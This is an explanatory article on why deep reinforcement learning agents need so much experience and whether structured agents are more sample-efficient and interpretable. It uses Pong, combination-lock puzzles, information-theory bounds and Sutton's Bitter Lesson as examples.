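# Learning from vast experience or from explicit structure: sample efficiency and interpretability in reinforcement learning agents

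## Reinforcement learning agents and where their knowledge is stored

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, usually a computer program, learns by trial and error how to act so as to collect reward. Researchers have applied it to board games, video games, robot control and the tuning of chemical reactions. In deep reinforcement learning, most of what the agent learns is stored in a neural network, a large mathematical function with adjustable numbers called weights. Such agents can become very skilled, but they often need far more practice than a person does, and their weights are hard to interpret. In a second tradition, researchers build agents from parts that a person can name, such as objects, rules and pieces of program code. They hope these agents will learn from less experience and that people will be able to inspect them. Whether either benefit exists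 and whether the two occur together are separate questions.

### Acting and learning

Researchers usually write a task down as a Markov decision process, and Mohan, Zhang and Lindauer (2024), in *Structure in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of the field, give the standard form. At each time step the environment is in some state s. The agent takes an action a, the environment moves to a new state s′ with probability P(s′ | s, a), and the agent receives a reward, a number R(s, a). The policy, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses: it gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards that follow, usually with a discount on later ones:

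G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.95, a point that arrives twenty steps from now counts for about 0.36 of a point today. The value of an action in a state is the return that the agent can expect if it takes that action and then follows its policy:

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a) + γQ(s′, a′)]

The value of a move is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of what comes next. Learning means finding a policy with the highest expected return.

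The video game Pong is a convenient example. *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong* (Lu, Xia and colleagues, 2026) describes the Atari version, in which the agent moves the right-hand paddle up and down against a computer-controlled paddle on the left. The agent gets +1 when the opponent misses the ball and −1 when it misses the ball itself. The first side to 21 points wins, so the undiscounted return for a whole game lies between −21 and 21. The agent sees a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. One image does not show which way the ball is travelling, so *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) gave its agent four consecutive frames at a time.

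At each step, the policy turns the frames into probabilities for up, down and stay. The agent draws one of these moves, and the game returns new frames and a reward, which is nearly always zero. When either side scores, the learning algorithm adjusts the weights. In the simplest method, called policy gradient, moves that came before a won point become slightly more probable and moves that came before a lost point become slightly less probable. Most of those moves had no effect on the outcome, so the useful ones can be identified only by averaging over a great many rallies.

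### Learning with and without a world model

The method just described is model-free, meaning that experience changes the policy directly and no part of the agent predicts what the game will do. A model-based agent also has a world model, which predicts the next state and reward from the current state and an action. The agent can use this model to plan, or to practise without playing the real game.

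Kaiser and colleagues built an agent of this kind, SimPLe, for Atari games. It plays the real game, at first at random, and trains a network to predict the next frame and reward. It then improves its policy by playing in the network's simulation of the game, and returns to the real game for more data. The cycle runs fifteen times. Because small prediction errors accumulate, each stretch of simulated play typically lasts only 50 steps before restarting from a situation recorded in the real game. In total, the agent takes about 100,000 real steps and 15.2 million simulated ones.

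A world model is a second place where knowledge of the game can be stored, though an agent can play well even if that knowledge is flawed. Lu and colleagues retrained five model-based agents on Pong, froze their world models, and had an independent player play inside them. In some sequences the ball vanished; in others it reversed for no reason or passed wrongly through a paddle. The team then trained new policies entirely inside the frozen models. The score of one agent, STORM, in the real game fell from 18.7 to −21.0, the lowest possible. One explanation they offer is that the model mainly supplies extra training examples close to what the agent is currently doing, while constant real play corrects it. Their follow-up tests supported this only in part, and each Pong result rests on one training run per agent. Still, the team repeated the frozen-model training with four of the five agents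 on 26 games, and each agent did worse in at least 22 of them.

### Pong in weights and Pong in rules

A small policy network for playing Pong reads an 80-by-80 image showing the difference between two frames, passes it through 200 intermediate units and outputs the probability of moving up. It has 80 × 80 × 200 weights leading into the units and 200 leading out, or 1,280,200 in all, stored as a long list of decimals. When plotted as an image, the weights of a single unit may show a streak along a path that the ball often takes. The weights therefore contain information about the game, but no single weight represents the ball or the fact that it bounces.

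A structured agent can start from much less. In *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) the state of Pong is six numbers: the heights of the two paddles, the ball's horizontal and vertical position, and its horizontal and vertical velocity. On top of these one can write a rule: work out where the ball will cross the paddle's line, and move towards that height. Suppose the ball is 60 units short of the line, 150 units from the top of the screen, and moving 4 units right and 4 down at each step. It will arrive in 15 steps, at height 210. If the bottom wall is at 194, the ball bounces and comes back up by the 16 units of overshoot, so it arrives at 178. A paddle at 120 should move down. (*Understanding the Challenges in Iterative Generative Optimization with LLMs* (2026) includes a Python program organised around such a prediction.)

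A reader can see from this rule that the agent does not try to aim. The rule also has no term for the opponent's paddle, so the agent cannot be relying on the opponent. Finding out whether the network does either would take an experiment.

The agent needs a source for the six numbers, however. Pong's ball is hard to find in the image because it covers only 8 of 33,600 pixels. *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by reading object positions from the game console's simulated memory. On a detection score where 100 is perfect, this method reaches 94.3 in Pong, while two neural networks that detect objects in the image reach 87.4 and 10.7. An agent that receives clean coordinates does not have to learn to locate objects, which is part of the task when playing from images.

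Most agents fall somewhere between the network and the rule. Delfosse and colleagues gave their agents the coordinates of each moving object in the last two frames, which for Pong makes twelve inputs, and trained a network with two layers of 64 units to choose actions from them. The inputs have names, but the policy is still some five thousand weights. The agent in *Object-Centric World Models from Few-Shot Annotations for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines object features with a neural world model. An agent can also pair a symbolic world model with a neural policy, or a neural world model with a symbolic policy. Calling an agent "structured" is therefore not very informative without specifying which part is structured.

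### Kinds of explicit structure

Mohan and colleagues treat structure as information about how a problem can be divided into parts, and they place four types on a scale. Latent structure, at one end, is a compressed code that the agent learns as a single block. Nothing in the code needs a name, so it does not count as explicit. Factored structure splits the block into separate variables. Relational structure adds how those variables or objects are related, and modular structure divides the task into subsystems that can each have their own policy or value function. The kinds of explicit structure that researchers most often build fit this scale fairly well, except that rules and programs are formats that can express more than one type.

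| Kind of structure | What it might hold in Pong | Type on the survey's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Factored state | Ball height, ball velocity and paddle height as separate variables | Factored |
| Objects and relations | A ball and two paddles; "the ball is above the paddle" | Relational |
| Rules | "If the ball meets a wall, its vertical velocity changes sign" | Often relational |
| Programs | A function that returns the point where the ball will arrive | No single type |
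| Modules | One part that tracks the ball and another that moves the paddle | Modular |
| Hierarchy of skills | A top policy that picks between "return safely" and "attack" | Modular |

Designers can also add structure at different points, which Mohan and colleagues sort into seven patterns and illustrate with a taxi that must learn to carry passengers. The designer can reduce the state to the taxi's location, the destination and whether anyone is aboard (abstraction), or add the time of day as an extra input (augmentation). The designer can also give an extra reward for waiting where passengers are common (auxiliary optimization), provide a model of the traffic (auxiliary model), or keep a store of policies for different districts (portfolio). Training can begin with an empty city and add traffic later (environment generation). The network can also have separate sections for finding passengers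 and planning routes (explicit design).

Some of these patterns add structure that remains in the finished agent and can be inspected, such as a traffic model or a store of district policies. Others, such as an additional reward or a graded series of practice cities, may speed up learning a great deal but leave the network as hard to read as before. Structure can therefore improve sample efficiency without improving interpretability. The survey's tally of publications, which counts researchers' aims and not their successes, shows a related split. Work on explicit design leans most towards interpretability, while work on structured models leans towards sample efficiency.

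### Counting experience and scoring play

The unit of experience is the environment step, which is one action in the real task and its result. Sample efficiency is how few steps an agent needs to reach a given level of performance. Theorists use a stricter definition, also given by Mohan and colleagues, which counts the time steps at which the policy's value is more than some margin ε below the best possible value. A lower count means the agent learns faster.

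Atari 100k, introduced by Kaiser and colleagues, is the usual test of learning from little data in Atari games. It allows 100,000 environment steps in each of 26 games. Each step covers four video frames, so the budget per game is 400,000 frames, or about two hours of play. The conventional budget is 50 million steps, which *Uncovering RL Integration in SSL Loss* (2024) puts at roughly 39 days.

Scores differ wildly in scale from game to game, so researchers convert them into a human-normalised score:

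(agent score − random score) / (human score − random score)

Lu and colleagues list scores in Pong of −20.7 for random play and 14.6 for a human. Their retrained copy of the TWISTER agent scored 17.7, which gives a normalised score of (17.7 + 20.7) / (14.6 + 20.7) = 38.4 / 35.3, or about 109%. The human reference is a professional games tester, according to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, so 100% marks one skilled person's level, not the maximum or an average. A perfect Pong score of 21 gives only 118%. In Breakout, random play scores 1.7 and the human reference is 30.5. Simulus, another retrained agent, scored 161.5, or 555%. An agent that scored 555% in one game and 0% in four others would have a mean of 111%, apparently better than human, but a median of 0%.

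Neither measure includes computation. SimPLe's 15.2 million imagined steps do not count toward the Atari 100k limit. Among the agents that Lu and colleagues retrained, DIAMOND needed 145 to 150 hours on a single graphics processor to learn one game from two hours of play, while DreamerV3 needed about four hours.

### Three senses of interpretability

There is no agreed measure of interpretability. Mohan and colleagues chose not to define a formal metric because any such metric may be subjective. They instead use a set of properties from the machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton, two of which matter most for a trained agent.

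Simulatability is whether a person can work out the agent's next action by following its rules by hand, as in the Pong calculation above. A policy written in symbols is not always simulatable. *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a user study that asked people whether they could follow how a Pong policy used each element of the game. The study's material includes a formula that cubes a weighted sum of paddle coordinates, with weights such as 0.085 and 0.51. Hardly anyone could calculate the result in their head, even though every symbol in the formula has a plain meaning.

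Decomposability, Lipton's term for having readable parts, is a weaker requirement. A person must be able to say what each component stands for, even if the whole is too large to follow. This can be enough to expose a fault. In the six-number version of Pong, the analysis in *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* helped identify a flaw that earlier work had found in learned Pong policies, a reliance on the position of the opponent's paddle. The opponent follows the ball, so the height of its paddle is a good guide to the height of the ball until the opponent moves differently.

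Explanation after training adds a separate account of the agent's behaviour without changing the agent. A saliency map, for example, marks the parts of the image that most affect the network's output. *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents* (2017) applied such maps to a network that beat the built-in Pong opponent more than 95% of the time. Somewhat surprisingly, as the ball approached and the agent lined up its winning shot, the map highlighted the area around the agent's own paddle and hardly any of the area around the ball. The map shows where the network is sensitive but not what rule it follows, so a person who studied it at length might still be unable to predict the next move.

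An agent can pass one of these tests and fail another, so a claim that some agent "is interpretable" needs the test attached.

### Experience from before the task

Environment steps count only experience within the task. A person who plays Pong for the first time has already spent years watching things move. Kaiser and colleagues suggest that people learn Atari games in minutes partly because they already know that balls roll and planes fly. A network that starts from random weights has no such background. A language model that writes a Pong program has trained on an enormous body of text, very possibly including descriptions of Pong and code for it. The rule about where the ball will cross the line needs no practice because the programmer supplied the knowledge.

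The step count leaves out all of this earlier experience. Comparing steps is fair between two agents that begin with the same background, but much less so between a person, an untrained network and a language model. Someone who needs a robot to learn a new job by the afternoon can reasonably ignore the earlier training, since it serves every job the robot will ever learn. But someone who asks which method learns more from each piece of experience has to include it. If the earlier training covered the test game, a low step count may reflect recall more than learning.

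## Why deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience

The best-known game-playing agents of the 2010s needed between weeks and thousands of years of continuous play. In 2015, DeepMind's deep Q-network (DQN) learned dozens of Atari games from the screen image. It took the conventional 50 million steps for each game, or about 930 hours of continuous play.

OpenAI Five, which plays the team game Dota 2, trained for 180 days, spread over ten months because of restarts. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) reports that it then beat the world champions in a best-of-three match and defeated 99.4% of human players in an online showcase. Many copies of the game ran at once, so the system played for far more than 180 days of game time. In 2018, before that run had ended, Andrey Kurenkov wrote in The Gradient's *Reinforcement learning’s foundational flaw* that OpenAI's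 Dota bots had thousands of years of experience.

AlphaStar, DeepMind's agent for the strategy game StarCraft II, trained for 44 days, which HotHardware's *DeepMind’s AlphaStar AI Achieves StarCraft II Grandmaster* equates with about 200 years of human play. It finished above 99.8% of ranked players, according to *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning*. Its network learned partly by reinforcement, but it also had help from supervised learning, in which it copied the moves in recorded human games (DeepMind, 2019).

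These figures show how much experience the developers used, but less might have been enough, since simulated games run quickly and there was little need to limit them. Experience takes longer to gather in other fields. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey, notes that a full simulation of a particle accelerator can take seconds per step and a detector simulation can take hours. A million steps at one hour each would take 114 years.

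Deep reinforcement learning needs so much experience for at least six reasons, which are easier to tell apart in a small puzzle than in a full game.

### Rare rewards and the combination lock

An episode is one attempt at a task, from start to finish. For example, the task might be to open a lock by pressing the correct one of two buttons at each of 20 steps. The agent earns a reward of 1 for opening the lock. After one wrong choice, it can earn nothing until the next episode.

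An agent that presses at random succeeds with probability (1/2)²⁰, or once in 1,048,576 episodes on average. If every episode lasts 20 steps, that is about 21 million steps. The 100,000 steps of Atari 100k would allow only 5,000 episodes, giving the agent about a 1 in 210 chance of succeeding even once.

If the agent has a notebook, it can record what it learns from each failure. It guesses at each position it has not seen before, and if the guess leads to a dead end, it writes down that the other button is right. Every failed episode settles at least one more position, so the agent knows the whole combination after at most 20 failures and opens the lock by the 21st episode. On average, half of its first guesses are right, so it needs an average of 11 episodes.

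This result assumes that the combination stays the same between episodes and that each button always has the same effect at a given position. It also assumes that the agent recognises each position when it returns to it and notices a dead end as soon as it enters one. There are only two buttons, so one failure is enough to identify the correct button; with ten buttons, the worst case is 20 × 9 + 1 = 181 episodes. The agent also has to keep trying to advance even though it has never received a reward for doing so.

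Of these, seeing where the agent went wrong matters most. An agent that remembers every failed sequence, but learns only at the end that the lock stayed shut, can avoid trying the same sequence twice. This only halves the average number of episodes it needs, to about 524,000.

Many standard agents behave like the random one here. A common exploration method, ε-greedy, usually takes the action with the highest estimated value and otherwise takes a random one. *Is Q-learning Provably Efficient?* (2018) works through such a lock for Q-learning, the method of learning action values from experience that DQN also uses. If all the estimates start at zero, they stay at zero until the first complete success, so the agent learns nothing from its failures. Random exploration merely slows learning in a task with a single choice per episode, but in a lock the experience it needs doubles with every added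 position, as *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) explains.

*Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) describes a boat that must move right N times to reach a chest. Each move right carries a small penalty, and the chest is equally likely to hold treasure or a bomb. An agent that follows its best estimate never goes there, because the chest is worth zero on average and the penalties make the trip a net loss. An agent that adds random moves needs around 2^N episodes, which for N = 50 is more than a quadrillion. An agent that assumes the chest holds treasure until it has seen otherwise needs at most N. Osband and colleagues attribute the inefficiency to random exploration, which never rules out an action, however clearly experience has shown it to be useless. They add that random exploration remains popular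 because the better methods are hard to compute in large problems.

Neural networks have the same problem. *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces* (2019) tested several deep agents on a lock in which a button had the opposite effect 10% of the time. On longer locks, PPO (proximal policy optimization, a widely used policy gradient method) never collected the reward. With a bonus for unfamiliar observations, it succeeded after many episodes. The paper's own agent, which has a separate exploration phase, earned less than the others during that phase but reached the best possible reward in most runs. *Kinematic State Abstraction and Provably Efficient Rich-Observation Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses a still harder lock with 100 steps and ten actions, on which random play succeeds with probability 10⁻¹⁰⁰. This lock also gives a small reward for actions that rule out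 the large one.

This applies to some games more than others. Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game that Kurenkov lists among DQN's failures, is close to a lock because the player must do many things correctly before scoring at all. In Pong, random play loses by an average of 20.7 points, so it still wins about one point every three games, which gives the agent something to learn from early on. Pong must therefore be slow to learn mostly for other reasons.

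### Passing credit back

After finding a reward, an agent must still work out which actions led to it, a problem known as credit assignment. Policy gradient gives every action before a success the same credit. This is correct for the lock, where all 20 presses were necessary, but not for Pong.

Q-learning is more selective but can be very slow. After each step it moves its estimate Q(s, a) towards

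r + γ max Q(s′, a′)

which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Suppose an agent makes this update once, straight after each step, and chooses at random between actions with equal estimates. When it first opens the lock, only the last press gains value, because the agent had already updated the earlier ones while everything ahead of them was still worth zero. The 19th press gains value the next time the agent arrives at the last position. That takes 19 lucky choices, or 2¹⁹ episodes on average. The 18th press takes another 2¹⁸, and so on back to the start:

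2¹⁹ + 2¹⁸ + … + 2 = 2²⁰ − 2

So the agent needs about a million episodes to find the reward and about a million more to carry its value back to the first button. If it had stored the successful episode and repeated the updates from the last step to the first, one pass would have been enough to carry the value back, with no new experience. *ReversedQ* (2026) introduces a variant of Q-learning that learns a pair of locks in fewer episodes than an earlier method, RandomizedQ.

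Discounting also makes it harder to learn from distant rewards. With γ = 0.95, a reward 100 steps away counts for 0.6% of its value, so the effect of an early action is tiny compared with the errors in the estimates. Raising γ gives distant rewards more weight, but it also makes the estimates noisier, because they include more of the randomness in the steps between.

### Noisy estimates and moving targets

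An agent that learns by policy gradient adjusts its weights in the direction that seems to raise the expected return. It estimates that direction from a noisy sample of episodes. Suppose that moving up at a certain moment in Pong raises the chance of winning the point from 50% to 55%. For that difference to be twice its standard error, the agent needs about 1,600 rallies, half with the move and half without. If the effect is one percentage point, it needs about 40,000. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as much data.

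Value-based methods have less of this noise because they do not wait for the end of the episode, but their training target keeps changing. In image classification, the correct label of a photograph stays the same throughout training, whereas the target in Q-learning includes the network's own estimate for the next state. Each weight update changes the estimates for many states at once, including some that serve as targets, so the network may spend much of its training fitting values that it will soon have to revise.

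The usual remedy is to compute the targets from an older copy of the network, which the agent holds fixed for a while and then replaces. This steadies learning but can slow it, because value moves back only one step per replacement. If the agent replaced the copy every 10,000 steps, the value of opening the lock would need 200,000 steps to reach the first position, twice the Atari 100k budget.

The maximum in the formula also biases the target upward. Suppose two actions are both worth 0 and each estimate is independently off by +1 or −1 with equal probability. The larger of the two estimates is +1 three times out of four, so on average the target is 0.5 too high. The agent then needs more experience to learn that the action it overrated is no better than the other.

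A recent experiment suggests that such noise increases the number of environment steps an agent needs. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (2026) added an ensemble of several value estimates, whose errors partly cancel, to BBF, a strong Atari agent with a large network. The resulting agent learned more than BBF from the same amount of experience on the Atari 100k benchmark. Enlarging BBF's network alone did not produce this gain.

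### Experience used once

Basic policy gradient also uses each episode for only one update, because its calculation is valid only for actions drawn from the current policy. Once the agent's weights change, the old episodes come from a slightly different policy, so the agent discards them and plays new ones. PPO makes a few updates from each batch before discarding it. Q-learning can reuse old experience because its update depends on what followed an action and is valid regardless of which policy chose that action. An agent such as DQN can therefore store its past steps in a replay buffer and train on each of them many times.

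*ExRL* (2026) compares two learning algorithms on a simulated robot task. A fixed, pretrained policy proposed 50 actions at a time, and the learner only decided how many to carry out before asking for a new proposal. A version based on Q-learning with stored data passed 90% success within about 3 million steps, while a PPO version with the same inputs and choices was still below 40% after about 40 million. Both learners started with the same knowledge, so the gap is hard to attribute to anything except how they learned, though the algorithms differ in more than reusing stored data. This is also only one task, and the faster method is the one the paper proposes, so a gap of that size should not be expected everywhere.

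Reusing experience has limits because a replay buffer contains only what the agent has already encountered. A million updates on failed attempts at the lock will not reveal the combination unless the agent also uses those failures to decide which combinations to try next.

### Learning to see from reward

An agent that plays from images has to learn to recognise positions, which the agent with the notebook could do from the start. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the first paper on DQN, calls control from raw images a long-standing challenge and notes that most earlier successes in such domains relied on hand-designed features.

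Suppose each observation of the lock consists of the position plus 30 random bits, like static on a screen. There are then 20 × 2³⁰, or about 21 billion, different observations. Even after thousands of episodes, an agent that looks up each one in its notebook will almost never find a match, so it is back to guessing. Before it can use what it has recorded, it has to discover that the 30 bits are irrelevant.

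A deep RL agent usually has to make this discovery through reward. Its network changes only in response to errors in predicted value or to the success of its actions, and neither signal identifies the ball. When nearly all rewards are zero and all the estimates are close to zero, a network that ignores the ball makes almost no error. The training signal for representing the ball grows only as the agent starts to win or lose points in ways that depend on it, but the agent can win few points until it represents the ball. People avoid this problem because they can already recognise a moving ball.

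### How much information a reward carries

Information theory allows a rough estimate of what a learner can get from a reward. If an agent succeeds with probability p, news of success or failure carries at most

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits on average. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers were equally likely. When failure is nearly certain, hearing of another failure changes very little. The 20 binary choices of the lock amount to 20 bits, so one can calculate how many episodes it would take to collect that much at a constant success rate:

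| Success rate p | Bits per episode, at most | Episodes to collect 20 bits, at least |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 20 |
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 43 |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 248 |
| 0.001 | 0.011 | about 1,750 |
| 1 in 2²⁰ | 0.00002 | about 980,000 |

The last row is close to the million episodes of random play. The agent with the notebook does so much better because it gains one bit of information each time it sees whether a new position led onward or to a dead end, without relying on the reward.

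In a video game, observations carry far more information than rewards. Locating the ball among the 33,600 pixels of the Pong screen can give up to 15 bits, and the agent receives a new image at every step, while a point gives at most one bit and comes rarely. These numbers are not directly comparable, because much of what an image contains is useless or repeats the previous one. Still, an agent that learns only from reward ignores most of what it receives. Predicting the next image is one way to use the rest, which is a large part of the case for world models. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (Lu et al.) treats data efficiency as a matter of which information an agent seeks, how it seeks it and what it retains.

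H(p) is also only an upper limit on the information. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) points out that when people say which of two outputs they prefer, their answers can be highly unpredictable yet reveal almost nothing about what they would want on reflection. Someone who chooses by tossing a coin produces one bit of unpredictability but no information about their preferences. If the answers are evenly split and each is correct 60% of the time, an answer carries 1 − H(0.6), or about 0.03 bits, so it takes more than 30 answers to get one bit. Lucky wins and unlucky losses similarly reduce the information in a game's score.

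### Information per episode in language models

In 2025 this argument became prominent in the training of language models. These models first learn to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Developers then often apply reinforcement learning, in which each episode is one long answer to, say, a mathematics problem, and the model receives a reward if the final result is correct.

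Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* examines low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains a small set of added weights and leaves a model's original weights unchanged. In reinforcement learning, LoRA did as well as training the entire model even at its smallest setting, rank 1, whereas small sets of added weights ran out of capacity in supervised learning on large datasets. The proposed explanation is that supervised learning provides information with every token, while policy gradient provides about one bit per episode, regardless of the episode's length. When an answer has thousands of tokens, policy gradient therefore provides roughly a thousand times less information per token.

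One experiment used about 10,000 problems with 32 attempts at each, which gives at most 320,000 bits at one bit per attempt. The rank-1 adapter had 3 million weights, more than enough to store that much information. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a well-known reasoning model, trained on 10,400 batches of 32 questions with 16 attempts each. That is 5.3 million episodes, so by the same count its entire reinforcement learning run provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about two-thirds of a megabyte.

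The result with small adapters does not prove the explanation, however, because a small adapter might also be enough if the model could already solve many of the problems and needed only a little training to do so reliably. The blog post *Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* describes a cleaner but much simpler test, with 60 small training runs in which a learner had to memorise one of N values. Learners shown the correct value needed about one episode, while those told only "right" or "wrong" needed a number of episodes that grew in proportion to N. This confirms the arithmetic for a learner with no prior knowledge, but a language model starts with prior knowledge.

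Reinforcement learning provides less information per token as tasks get longer. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) estimates that predicting text offers about 3 bits per token for most of training. Reinforcement learning offers less than 0.0001 bits per token on answers of more than 10,000 tokens, and less than a millionth of a bit per token on tasks that take a million tokens. The essay notes that these are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that scoring partial success would raise the limit for reinforcement learning somewhat. The bits also differ in value, since knowing whether a solution worked is usually more useful than knowing the wording of a stranger's comment on a website. Reasoning models had already made large gains in mathematics and programming when the essay was published. The essay hypothesizes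 that reinforcement learning gives models depth in the tasks it covers but little breadth beyond them.

The one-bit limit applies only to the success signal and to algorithms that learn from nothing else. When a model solves a mathematics problem by reasoning alone, it generates thousands of tokens itself, and the only information it receives from outside is whether its answer was correct. An agent that plays a game or runs a program also sees the effects of its actions, so it can learn more than one bit from an episode.

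### What the theory of small problems guarantees

Theorists have worked out how much data the best possible algorithm needs if the task is small enough to write down as a table, with one row for every combination of state and action. Azar, Munos and Kappen (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, proved that the number of samples required is of the order

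SA log(SA/δ) / ((1 − γ)³ε²)

S is the number of states and A is the number of actions. The discount γ is the same as before. ε is the largest acceptable error in the action values, and δ is the probability that the method's error exceeds ε. Rewards lie between 0 and 1. A sample is one observed transition. The learner has a simulator that can start in any state with any action.

The formula includes SA because the learner has to try every pair of state and action, and 1/ε² because sampling error falls with the square root of the number of samples. It also includes the cube of the horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent looks. The horizon is 20 steps for γ = 0.95 and 100 for γ = 0.99, so going from the first to the second multiplies the requirement by 125. In a simpler argument, values can be as large as 1/(1 − γ) and an error in the estimated transitions can accumulate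 over equally many steps, so the total error can grow with the square of the horizon and the number of samples with its fourth power. Azar and colleagues reduced the fourth power to the third by showing that the random variation in a whole return is smaller than the sum of the worst cases at each step.

The three published an extended version in 2013. In *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, Zurek and Chen (2026) found gaps in its proof that no algorithm can do better. Zurek and Chen also proved upper and lower bounds for finding a near-optimal policy that match up to a constant factor when the learner decides in advance how often to sample each state-action pair.

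Dividing each of the six numbers that describe Pong into ten levels gives a million states. With three actions, γ = 0.95 and ε = 1, the formula gives a bound of about 24 billion samples, before constants and the logarithm. This is a worst case over all tasks of that size, and Pong should need far fewer because most moves have predictable effects. Treating the variables separately also makes the table much smaller. If the state is instead a raw image of 80 by 80 pixels, each either on or off, there are 2⁶⁴⁰⁰ possible states, a number with 1,927 digits. Most of these never occur in the game, but a table treats any two images as unrelated, so the agent can't apply what it learns with the ball in one place to the ball one pixel to the left.

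Deep RL works because a neural network can apply what it learns from one image to others. The theorem doesn't cover this kind of generalization, so its bound neither predicts how many steps DQN needs nor sets a minimum. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Chi and colleagues, 2026) says that complete results of this kind exist only for relatively basic settings.

A simulator that can start anywhere removes the need to explore, and a table removes the need to learn perception. Even with both, standard versions of Q-learning need more samples than necessary in some cases. Methods that first estimate a model of the task and then plan with it achieve optimal sample efficiency with a simulator, in live play, and with a fixed set of recorded data. It is still unknown whether a model-free method can do so in all three settings while keeping its smaller memory use.

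### Missing knowledge and wasteful learning

Even a learner that made perfect use of everything it saw would need some of this experience to learn perception and to explore, since it would still have to find out what the objects are, what the buttons do and where the rewards are. Deep reinforcement learning algorithms need the rest because they make poor use of information the agent has already received. They propagate value back one step at a time, rely on noisy gradients, train toward moving targets, discard episodes and repeatedly try the same dead ends.

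In the lock problem, someone who knows the combination needs one episode, the agent with the notebook needs up to 21, and random play needs about a million. Not knowing the combination therefore adds at most 20 episodes, and poor exploration adds the rest. This division changes if the agent cannot recognise the positions, because the notebook is useless until it learns to do so.

Kurenkov attributes most of the need for experience to missing knowledge. He compares reinforcement learning to a person who has never played any game, is told which moves are legal but not what the aim is, and works out the rest by losing thousands of times. This fairly describes how DQN started, but it fits the larger agents less well. OpenAI's bots received the state of the game through a programming interface, as Kurenkov points out, so they did not have to learn to interpret images. AlphaStar had human games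 to imitate. Both still needed centuries of play or more. They were trained to play at the top level, which takes people years to reach too, but 10,000 hours of practice is only a little over one year of continuous play. Neither agent had anything like a person's general knowledge, so the two cases show only that supplying part of the missing knowledge was not enough to bring training time close to a person's.

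Replay buffers and ensembles make learning less wasteful but don't make an agent more interpretable. Supplying knowledge can make it more interpretable if the knowledge comes in named parts, but the knowledge can equally well come as the weights of a network trained on other data. The notebook, which lists a button for each of 20 positions, is easy to read, but a network that memorised the same 20 facts and explored in the same way would open the lock just as quickly.

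## The case for learning from experience with little built in

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of modern reinforcement learning, thinks it is usually a mistake for programmers to build knowledge into agents, even if agents need so much practice partly because they start with so little knowledge. He claims that agents without built-in knowledge end up performing better, not that they learn from less experience. He also claims that computation will become cheap enough to give them the practice they need.

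### The Bitter Lesson

In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) draws this conclusion from 70 years of AI research. He starts from the fact that computation keeps getting exponentially cheaper. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much after a decade. Researchers tend to plan as if their computing power will never grow. That is nearly true during a single project, when building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to do better, but it is badly wrong over a somewhat longer period.

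His next premise is that search and learning can keep improving with more computation. Search means considering the consequences of possible actions before choosing one. On a faster computer, a chess program that searches can examine more positions, and one that learns can play more practice games. A hand-written rule that a rook is worth five pawns does not improve with a faster computer.

Sutton accepts that built-in knowledge always helps in the short term, but says progress then levels off, partly because researchers who are encoding knowledge have less time to work on methods that scale. Built-in knowledge also tends to complicate programs in ways that make extra computation harder to use. He grants that the two approaches need not conflict, but thinks they usually do in practice.

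He cites four cases as evidence. In 1997, a program that relied on massive search beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to encode how people understand the game. Search combined with learning achieved the same in Go 20 years later. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat programs built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, neural networks replaced hand-designed detectors of edges and other features.

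Sutton does not look for cases in which built-in knowledge lasted, so we cannot tell from his examples how often it fails. Chess also fits the pattern less neatly than he suggests. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov, had much the same design as later champion programs, which combined a huge search with features that human grandmasters had worked out by hand. Such programs dominated computer chess for another two decades. They eventually lost to a program without those features, as Sutton would expect, but anyone who needed a strong chess program in 2005 was right to include such features.

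The essay's second argument does not depend on the price of computation. Sutton holds that the contents of minds are "tremendously, irredeemably complex", so programmers should stop looking for simple ways to represent space, objects, other agents or symmetries, and build in only the methods an agent needs to find such things out. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on reinforcement learning and games, lends this some support, reporting that nobody managed to write successful rules of thumb for Go, so programs had to learn the knowledge. But the argument also suggests a problem for interpretability, because knowledge too complex to write down may also be too complex to read once an agent has learned it.

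### The Era of Experience

The language models of the early 2020s learned mainly from human writing. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), Silver and Sutton argued that this approach alone limits what AI can achieve. Human data contain only what people already know, and human judges cannot reward a strategy whose merit they fail to see. To go further, agents have to produce their own data by acting and observing the results. The essay's main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind program that proves theorems. It started with about 100,000 formal proofs by human mathematicians, then generated 100 million more by interacting with a system that checks proofs.

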